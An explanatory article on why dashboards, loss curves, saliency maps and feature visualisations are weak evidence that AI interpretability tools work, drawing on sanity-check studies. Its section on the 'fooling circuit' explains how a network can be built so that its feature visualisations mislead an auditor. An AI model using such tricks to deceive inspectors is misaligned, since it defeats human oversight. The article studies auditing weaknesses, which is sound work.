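# Loss curves, feature displays and spot checks as evidence that an AI safety tool works

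## Dashboards, spot checks and what makes a check informative

An AI safety tool is a method for understanding, training, testing or monitoring an AI system to make it safer. Some tools read the numbers inside a model to find out what information it is using. Others train the model further or scan what it writes for signs of trouble. Many tools are themselves trained networks, and like any software, they can be faulty. People deciding whether a tool works often base much of their judgment on looking at a plot of the training loss (the number that training pushes down), a page of examples or a few sampled outputs.

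An informal check is a judgement that a person makes from curves, displays or samples, without a comparison or a pass mark set beforehand. Informal checks catch many faults, but a faulty tool can also pass them, sometimes nearly as often as a sound one. In that case, a pass is weak evidence that the tool works. Many of the examples come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and require a little technical background.

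### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token in its context. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model with a layer of 512 neurons, each of which outputs one number in the activation. These numbers encode information about the text so far, but there is no record of what each one represents.

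A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, to build a probe for French text, the researcher collects activations from French and English sentences and adjusts w and b until p is high for the French sentences and low for the English ones. The researcher must choose the property in advance and usually supply labelled examples of it.

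A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no such choice. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons are hard to read: one neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. On one hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. An SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

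z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x ≈ W z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one latent, a unit of the dictionary. The matching column of W is that latent's direction, and b is a constant offset. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described a dictionary of about 34 million latents trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of that dictionary's latents were active on a given token.

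Writing x̂ for the reconstruction W z + b, the loss that Templeton and colleagues used is the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The sparsity penalty falls as fewer latents activate or as they activate more weakly, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty must include the length ‖Wᵢ‖ of each direction. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every Wᵢ to match, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

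The raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers commonly report explained variance instead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, defines it as

R² = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

where E is an average over inputs and Var(x) is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. An SAE that returned the mean activation for every input would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 0.65 for all three of their SAEs. The figure measures copying and nothing else: in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE reached about 0.67 on artificial data while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 true features.

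### What a researcher looks at

Training produces a loss curve automatically, and it is usually the first thing anyone sees. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked a gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality. They used the loss instead because dictionaries with low loss tended to contain interpretable latents, but they called it "only a proxy for what we actually care about". Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single number they could use as they would a test loss, and found none that satisfied them. One candidate, the total information in the dictionary and the data together, generally did not track how interpretable the latents seemed.

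A falling curve is weak evidence even in ordinary machine learning. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2019) warned that training "fails silently", since a misconfigured network usually raises no error and just works a bit worse. An off-by-one bug can let a language model see the token it is supposed to predict, which makes the loss fall steeply. Karpathy's remedy was to state beforehand what the loss should be, so that the curve can be checked against a definite value. For instance, a classifier that chooses among n categories should start training with a loss of −log(1/n), about 2.30 for ten categories, and any other starting value points to a bug.

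People inspect SAEs mostly through dashboards, which are pages of plots, examples and summary numbers used to judge a tool or a training run. The public website Neuronpedia offers search over 50 million latents and similar vectors. According to its help page, *SAE Features*, each latent's page shows its top-activating examples (the inputs that activate it most strongly), basic statistics, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Many pages also include a label that a language model wrote after reading the top examples. Some labels have an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model given only the label can predict which texts activate the latent. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the latent.

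Such pages can be very persuasive. The top examples for one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet are passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. The activation histogram, which counts how often a latent fires at each strength, includes weak activations as well as strong ones. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues checked what share of the active tokens were Arabic. The share was 98% at high strengths, the only range the top examples cover, but 25% where the latent barely fired. It was 81% overall, compared with 0.13% in the training text.

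The remaining informal check is reading a handful of outputs. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, then read the output. A developer who has just trained a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests does much the same by trying a few prompts and reading the replies. How many replies the developer needs to read depends on how rare the fault is.

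### Why people settle for looking

A dashboard page opens in seconds, but more careful checks take time and money. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score latents and neurons without knowing which was which, using samples from the whole range of activation strengths. Latents did far better, with a median score of 12 against 0 for neurons. But the work was slow and covered only 162 latents and neurons, while the model's main dictionary alone had 4,096 latents. They also considered having a language model predict every activation from the labels, and estimated that for a layer with 100,000 latents this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 per 4,096-token text at 2023 prices.

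The other reason is that the right answer is usually unknown. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives this as the reason the field relies on proxy measures. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had no measure they trusted more than human judgement.

Researchers joked about this themselves. *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features*, an April Fools post from 2024, asks whether SAE latents reflect the model or only patterns in its data, and reports, deadpan, that researchers who have spent a lot of time with dashboards think the model more likely. It then presents invented latents, including one that fires on scripture and on Monty Python and another whose activation pattern spells "let me out of the box" in Morse code. Joseph Bloom, a co-author, was helping to run Neuronpedia at the time,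 so the joke came from people who built real dashboards. One of the authors explained in a comment that the more realistic inventions were close to latents they had seen in real models, and that the post was meant to make people wary of overly complicated stories about their results. The post contains no measurements, but it suggests that practitioners knew how much of their confidence came from hours of browsing.

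### When a good look counts as evidence

A check is informative only if a broken tool would be likely to fail it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(looks good | works) / P(looks good | broken)

The likelihood ratio of a check is the probability that a working tool looks good on it divided by the probability that a broken tool does. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a tool works, and a working tool looks good 95% of the time. If a broken tool also looks good 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and a good result raises the probability that the tool works from 50% to about 54%. If a broken tool looks good only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 and a good result raises the probability to 95%.

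| How often a broken tool looks good | Likelihood ratio of a good look | Probability of working after a good look | Probability of working after a bad look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 5% |

The last column shows why experienced engineers are right to keep looking. A working tool rarely looks bad, so even the lenient check is informative when a tool does. Looking is a reasonable way to find faults, but a much poorer way to show that there are none. Karpathy recommends spending hours scanning thousands of training examples, and found duplicates and corrupted images that way.

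How a person chooses what to look at also changes the ratio. A worthless SAE with 4,096 latents might, by luck, have pages that seem to make sense for one latent in a hundred. A page drawn at random would then look good 1% of the time, but a researcher who browses until something interesting turns up would almost certainly find one of the 41 or so good-looking pages. So the same page can be strong evidence if it was drawn at random and almost none if it was found by searching. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they cherry-picked the latents they analysed in detail, and their interface lets readers sort the rest at random.

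Looking at more pages adds less evidence than it would if the looks were independent. If they were, seventeen favorable looks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise a probability of 50% to about 95%. But whatever makes one page of a broken tool look sensible, such as the underlying text being sensible, is likely to do the same for the next page.

The weak point here is the 80%, which is invented. For a real tool, nobody knows the corresponding number until somebody shows people a broken version. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did this in *Interpreting Interpretability* for an older generation of tools, which rank the inputs to a prediction by importance. They surveyed 197 data scientists about a model that predicted income from census data. For 97 of them, the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared as the most important and vice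 versa. The two groups did not differ measurably in how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment, so the likelihood ratio for those two judgements was probably close to 1. The scrambling did lower people's confidence in the underlying model, so they had not missed it altogether. The study used charts for tabular data rather than pages for latents, so the result may not carry over in detail.

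Others have asked for the same standard without the arithmetic. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the visual appeal of many methods can give a false sense of comprehension, and that researchers too rarely state what result would prove them wrong. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, and says researchers should ask how likely their method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for the same standard, and for clear criteria of success or failure before anyone uses an interpretation to debug a model.

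### Null models, positive controls and baselines

Researchers can estimate both percentages in the likelihood ratio, provided they build the right comparison.

A null model is a version of the system or tool with the thing to be detected removed. In a hearing test, an audiologist can play silence, and if the patient often presses the button anyway, the audiologist has reason to discount the other presses. Karpathy's version is to train the network with every input set to zero. If it does no worse than the network trained on real data, the real network is extracting nothing from its inputs. In interpretability, the usual null model is a network with randomised weights. The share of null models that look good estimates P(looks good | broken), at least for the kind of breakage that the null model imitates.

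A positive control is a test case with a planted, known answer that a working tool must find, such as a smouldering match held under a smoke alarm. Karpathy's is to train a network on as few as two examples, which should drive the loss to about zero if the set-up is sound. For SAEs, *SynthSAEBench* supplies artificial activations that mix known features, so that a researcher can count how many the SAE recovers. A positive control can also test people. In a study with 11 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a conspicuous spike in the plots. Only four participants raised any doubt about it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Because a planted case may be easier than a real one, passing a positive control doesn't prove that a tool works, though failing one is close to decisive evidence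 that it doesn't.

A baseline is a simpler method, given the same task, that the tool must beat to justify its use. Forecasters, for example, compare their predictions with the rule that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Bricken and colleagues used neurons as the baseline for their SAE's latents. They gave a language model the label of a latent and asked it whether that latent would make a particular output token more likely. The model was right 74% of the time with labels for latents and 58% with labels for neurons, while guessing would have given 50%. The SAE therefore added about 16 of the 24 points above chance, and the neurons gave the other 8 without training an SAE.

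## Saliency maps that look the same when the network is randomised

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered to a model's output. For a photograph that a classifier labels as a bird, the map scores every pixel and displays the scores as a heat map. If the bright pixels cover the bird, people tend to conclude that the classifier recognised the bird. If they cover the sky behind it, people suspect that the classifier learned a shortcut from its training photographs.

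Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary classifier, so the developers of these methods often judged them by how good the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from trained networks with maps from randomised networks. Some widely used methods produced nearly the same map for both.

### How gradient maps and Guided Backprop work

An image classifier computes a score S for each class. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the winning score with respect to the image x:

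E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry in the gradient estimates how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter and the rest stayed the same. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the score and working back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's weights. A ReLU passes the signal back only if its input was positive when the network processed the image.

Guided Backprop adds one rule. At every ReLU it also discards any negative signal arriving from above:

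R_below = 1[f > 0] · 1[R_above > 0] · R_above

Here f is the ReLU's activation, R is the signal being passed back through the network, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ordinary gradient uses only the bracket with f. Guided Backprop maps are usually cleaner and more attractive, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that there is no clear sense in which this makes them better.

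A network with two input pixels shows how the extra rule can hide a change in the weights. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and S = 2h₁ − 3h₂. For the input (3, 1), both ReLUs are active and the gradient is (2 − 3, 2 + 3) = (−1, 5), so the score is five times as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first. Guided Backprop discards the −3 and returns (2, 2). Changing the top weights from 2 and −3 to 0.5 and −8 changes the gradient to (−7.5, 8.5), which is a very different map. Guided Backprop now returns (0.5, 0.5), which looks the same as (2, 2) once the software rescales the brightness. New weights with different signs would have changed the guided map too, so in a network this small the rule does not always hide the change.

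### Randomising the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In the weight test, they took a trained network, replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights were left. They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, and also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the rest trained. A map that helps with debugging has to depend on what the network learned, so it should change when the weights are randomised.

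The label test used a second network, trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. This network had memorised arbitrary labels and did no better than guessing on new images. If saliency maps explain how a network relates images to their labels, its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the true labels.

To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

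- the rank correlation between pixel values, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance
- the same correlation after removing the minus signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each patch

They calibrated the measures by comparing gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so a high score meant the maps really were similar.

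The study covered several methods besides the gradient and Guided Backprop. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by that pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. GradCAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

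| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up | Pass |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs scramble | Outline stays, signs change | Depends on the measure |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but the digit still lights up | Fail |

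Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed. The most striking example was a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Guided Backprop produced almost indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights, and both maps clearly outlined the bones.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Guided Backprop and its variants produced the maps that most resembled this output, and their maps also changed least when the network was randomised. An object's edges often coincide with what a person expects a classifier to use, so people can easily mistake an outline of the object for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

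### Why a random network still gives a sharp map

One reason the maps look the same is that some methods copy the input into them. Gradient × input is the clearest case. The background of an MNIST image is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and only the digit can show up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by keeping an image fixed and replacing the gradient with random numbers. The structure of the image still dominated the result, especially for images that are mostly blank. Randomising the network does scramble the signs of the values in these maps, so their rank correlation with the original maps dropped to about zero as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation between absolute values stayed high, and a heat map of absolute values doesn't show the changes in sign.

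Even the plain gradient can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂S/∂x_ij = Σₖ Σₗ a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl

where k and l run from −1 to 1 and a is 1 wherever the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of uniform brightness, the nine values of a are all the same, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At an edge some of the ReLUs are on and others are off, and the gradient takes a different value. None of this depends on training, because a random filter has the same effect. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only tentatively that the principle extends to deeper networks, but it fits an observation in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that SmoothGrad maps don't dissolve into pure noise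 as the weights become random. They turn into something like a noisy edge detector.

Guided Backprop has a further problem, similar to the two-pixel example. In a 2018 theoretical analysis, Weili Nie and colleagues found that it partly reconstructs the input image. Leon Sixt and colleagues later proved that, for the family of methods that includes Guided Backprop, the calculation that carries the signal down through many layers approaches multiplication by a rank-one matrix, which turns every incoming signal into a multiple of the same pattern. The upper layers can make the whole map brighter or dimmer but can hardly change what it depicts. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues repeated the weight test on another photograph classifier, VGG-16. Guided Backprop and several related methods were again insensitive to the higher layers' weights.

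### Do the tests show what they seem to show?

Yona and Greenfeld objected that the choice of task confounds the weight test. An MNIST image contains one digit and no other lit pixels, so a random network may well respond to the digit. The correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps could be alike because both are right. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single centred object.

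They put the point in causal terms. The task determines both what the network learns and which images people test it on, so a fair test has to take in other tasks that could have produced the same image. Writing E(x; M) for the map of image x under network M, they proposed measuring

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is an untrained one. The original test considers only the natural task.

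Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks where the right map for a trained network should differ from any map a random network would give. In one task, the network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. For the most realistic task, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. This network was about 77% accurate. On all these tasks, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient gave different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with several objects, both methods also highlighted the correct object.

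This refutes the general claim that Guided Backprop maps are independent of the model, but it doesn't justify how people were using the maps. Yona and Greenfeld agree that, on ordinary MNIST, the guided maps for trained and random networks are about the same. Even if both maps are accurate, someone who sees the digit highlighted learns almost nothing about whether the network was trained, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Their results are also compatible with the finding about higher layers. A network trained on one of the special tasks differs from a random one in its lower layers too, and Guided Backprop may well respond to those differences.

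Yona and Greenfeld's more lasting criticism is that the test is too weak to rank methods. They accept that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it, but many methods can produce maps that do. A program that returned fresh random noise for every network would pass both tests, because its maps would never match. Passing therefore rules out one kind of fault but doesn't show that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes.

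When layers are randomised from the top down, the lower layers at first still extract the features they learned, so a sound map could reasonably keep some of its structure. High similarity at an early stage is therefore weaker evidence against a method than high similarity after the last layer is randomised. Randomising only a single layer helps address this problem, and Guided Backprop's maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer Adebayo and colleagues chose.

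Whether integrated gradients passes the randomisation test depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed it with and without the final multiplication by the input. As they randomised an Inception network, the maps made without the multiplier soon looked random, and their SSIM was roughly half that of the usual version. The rank correlation fell to near zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random. Integrated gradients therefore passes by rank correlation with or without the multiplier, but the multiplier makes it do much worse by SSIM, which is closer to what a person looking at the picture would notice. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplier.

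They also found that the result for images didn't carry over to text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and randomised it in the same way. Both versions of integrated gradients changed immediately, and the typical similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. For text, the method sums the values for all the numbers that represent a word, so positive and negative values largely cancel and little of the input's structure survives. These comparisons averaged over only ten inputs. The type of network may also matter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects in an image, and found that the explanations for one of them, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

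The criticism of Guided Backprop as a debugging tool therefore holds up on ordinary image tasks, but the criticism of integrated gradients applies only to multiplying by the input and displaying attributions without their signs.

### Can people spot a defective model from its maps?

Similarity scores cannot show whether a saliency map would fool a person. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs, the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, three methods that had done comparatively well on the randomisation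 tests.

One model was sound, another had a random top layer, and a third had been trained on shuffled labels. In a fourth condition, the sound model had to classify breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected the three defective set-ups, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the maps as their reason.

The remaining model had learned a shortcut, because all the training photographs of each breed had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. Its test photographs had these backgrounds too, so its predictions presumably did little to reveal the fault. With gradient maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the sound model to 2.35 for this one, and with SmoothGrad it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With integrated gradients it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05. Most participants noted that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some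 still recommended the model. No group judged the models without maps, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the maps and how much to the odd backgrounds. Dog breeds are also easy to check by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they don't know.

A larger study added the missing group. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had 200 participants rate dog classifiers on the same scale, and warned only some of them that a model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested two explanations that are not saliency maps. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, and influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings:

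| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating from 4 (approval) to 3 (indecision). This was some improvement, since people with no explanation gave both models a 4, but a company that ships any model that isn't clearly rejected would still have shipped this one. People with influence functions gave every model a 3, so the explanation did not help them tell a good model from a bad one.

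In the same study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag pasted onto all the training images of one age group. This is a positive control, because the right map for a tagged image must highlight the tag. Guided Backprop did best, with a similarity of 0.81 to the ideal map, against 0.65 to 0.67 for the other three methods. But its maps also differed least between a network that relied on the tag and one that ignored it. The similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.68 on tagged images, against 0.51 to 0.55 for the other methods, plausibly because a printed tag has sharp edges. On untagged images it was 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.39. Someone who had run only the positive control would have chosen the method that was worst at showing whether a network used the tag.

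All four saliency methods performed poorly when the irrelevant signal was a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the irrelevant signal in advance, and concludes that some of them may be effective. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about the signal, but testing whether people notice that information requires a study with people.

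Kaur and colleagues' experiments with tabular data give some idea of why people miss this problem. Models got about the same deployment ratings when their charts were scrambled as when they were correct. The survey used two tools: GAMs, which are models simple enough to plot directly, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. About two-thirds of the participants rated the model above neutral for deployment. Yet at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant for any type of chart, and around half did not understand it at all. One participant shown scrambled SHAP charts went through a person's education, job, marriage and race and concluded that the prediction of a high income "makes actual sense". People with more experience of machine learning gave lower deployment ratings, so expertise helped somewhat.

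A follow-up, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), suggests that even correct charts can make things worse. The researchers randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and gave each a notebook with income data and a trained model. Four groups had an interpretability tool, two with static charts and two with interactive dashboards. The fifth had only an ordinary set-up with pointers to useful code. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

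The group without a tool got 59% of the answers right, while the groups with one got between 41% and 44%. Each question had five options and the researchers counted two as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. People with a tool finished in 3 to 5 minutes on average, compared with almost 20 for those without. Interactive features didn't improve accuracy, and users found the dashboards took more effort than the static charts. The practitioners without a tool read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, so they may have done better because they had to investigate the model themselves.

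## Feature images and top examples that misdescribe a neuron

A saliency map explains a network's output for one input. To describe what a neuron or latent responds to in general, researchers usually use two other displays. The first is a feature visualisation, an artificial image optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The second is the unit's top-activating examples, which SAE dashboards also show. Both displays show only what activates the unit most strongly, and neither shows similar inputs that don't activate it.

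### Making the two displays

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the standard recipe for images. The program starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation a(x) would change with each pixel, and moves the image x a small step η in that direction:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

The procedure repeats this, typically for a few hundred steps. On its own, it produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit but don't occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues describe two common remedies: penalising fine detail, and randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the unit after such changes. These constraints make the image easier to interpret, but the researcher chooses them, and they affect what it looks like.

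Top-activating examples take less work to produce than feature images. The researcher runs a dataset through the network and keeps the ten or twenty inputs that activate the unit most strongly.

Olah and colleagues warn that optimisation usually gives "just one extremely positive example". Optimising an image for one unit in Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes. The unit's dataset examples included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur, so the unit was responding mostly to fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

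Feature images do carry information. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs strongly activated it. Participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with top-activating photographs, the simpler baseline, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was easy by design, because each pair contained one of the most activating photographs and one of the least activating. The results therefore provide little evidence about inputs in between, such as those that produce 70% of the maximum response.

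### A circuit that displays an arbitrary picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can choose what its feature visualisations depict. Their "fooling circuit" has six units. Unit F responds to feathers, and unit D responds to doughnuts. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimisation. The other three combine these signals, using a constant k larger than any activation of D or F:

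B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100. For a photograph of a feather, let F = 30, D = 2 and E = 1. Then B = ReLU(2 − 100) = 0 and C = ReLU(30 + 100 − 100) = 30, so A has the same output as the feather unit. For a half-finished visualisation, let F = 3, D = 20 and E = 0. Then B = 20 and C = ReLU(3 − 100) = 0, so A has the same output as the doughnut unit. Each optimisation step therefore makes the image more like a doughnut, and the finished visualisation of A shows a doughnut, although A doesn't respond to doughnuts in photographs.

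The circuit depends on E, which was easy to train because optimised images start as noise and never come to look like photographs. E classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues then built a circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, so that each unit's feature image showed another unit's picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a small modification, they could make a unit's feature image show the Mona Lisa.

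A second method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added components that are inactive at ordinary activation levels and dominate at higher ones. When they did this in ResNet-50, another image-classification network, the optimised images for all 512 units of one layer became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

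This is a serious problem for an outside auditor who inspects a company's model through feature images, but it isn't evidence that ordinary networks contain such circuits. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the attack assumes bad intent, that an auditor who knew of a particular trick could easily detect it, and that D and F keep their original pictures.

### Do feature images work in ordinary networks?

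Geirhos and colleagues proposed a sanity check for unmodified networks. If a feature image for the class "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. For ten randomly chosen classes, they measured the rank correlation between the activations produced by feature images and by photographs at each layer of Inception-V1. They rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0.

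Through the first two-thirds of the network, feature images scored about 0 for similarity to photographs of their own class. By this measure, an image optimised for "cat" was no more like a cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

A reviewer asked whether the feature images failed only because they were unlike anything in the training data. In response, Geirhos and colleagues measured how alike same-class photographs are in two other collections, one of which, NINCO, contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, those photographs were still much more like each other than feature images were like ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though feature images may be stranger than anything in NINCO.

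The check covers one network, one visualisation method and units in the last layer. It shows that feature images excite those units through a different path in the network than photographs do, which undermines the claim that feature images explain how the network processes photographs. They can still help people guess what excites a unit, as the 82% accuracy in Borowski's experiment indicates. Passing the check would not prove much either. If every cow in the training data stood on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass, and a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass without showing that the unit ignores the cow.

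### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a feature image could be guaranteed to be reliable. They treated a unit as a function f and assumed that visualisation works perfectly, so that it reveals the inputs where f is lowest and highest, along with the values f_min and f_max. A person who knows only this can guess the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every other input and never be wrong by more than

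(f_max − f_min)/2

For neural networks in general, no other rule has a better guarantee. For example, one function of a single input between 0 and 1 stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs to 1. Another climbs from 0 to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.5, then stays there. Both have their lowest value at input 0 and their highest at input 1, so they can have identical visualisations. But at 0.5 the first function equals 0 and the second equals 1, so a user can't even work out from the visualisation whether the response there is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

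Knowing that f is piecewise linear, or that it only rises or only falls, doesn't help. Of the kinds of function Geirhos and colleagues considered, exact prediction is guaranteed only for constants and straight lines in a single input. If the user knows a low enough limit on how fast f can change, they can at least answer the question about minimum and maximum. The argument also applies to top-activating photographs, since two functions can share the same ten highest points and differ almost everywhere else.

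These worst-case results prove that a misleading function exists, but they don't show how often training produces one, and Borowski's participants evidently did well with the units they saw. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature images to explore a network and advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Top-activating examples are also limited by the dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who used only one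 of these datasets would have found a tidy explanation that was probably wrong.

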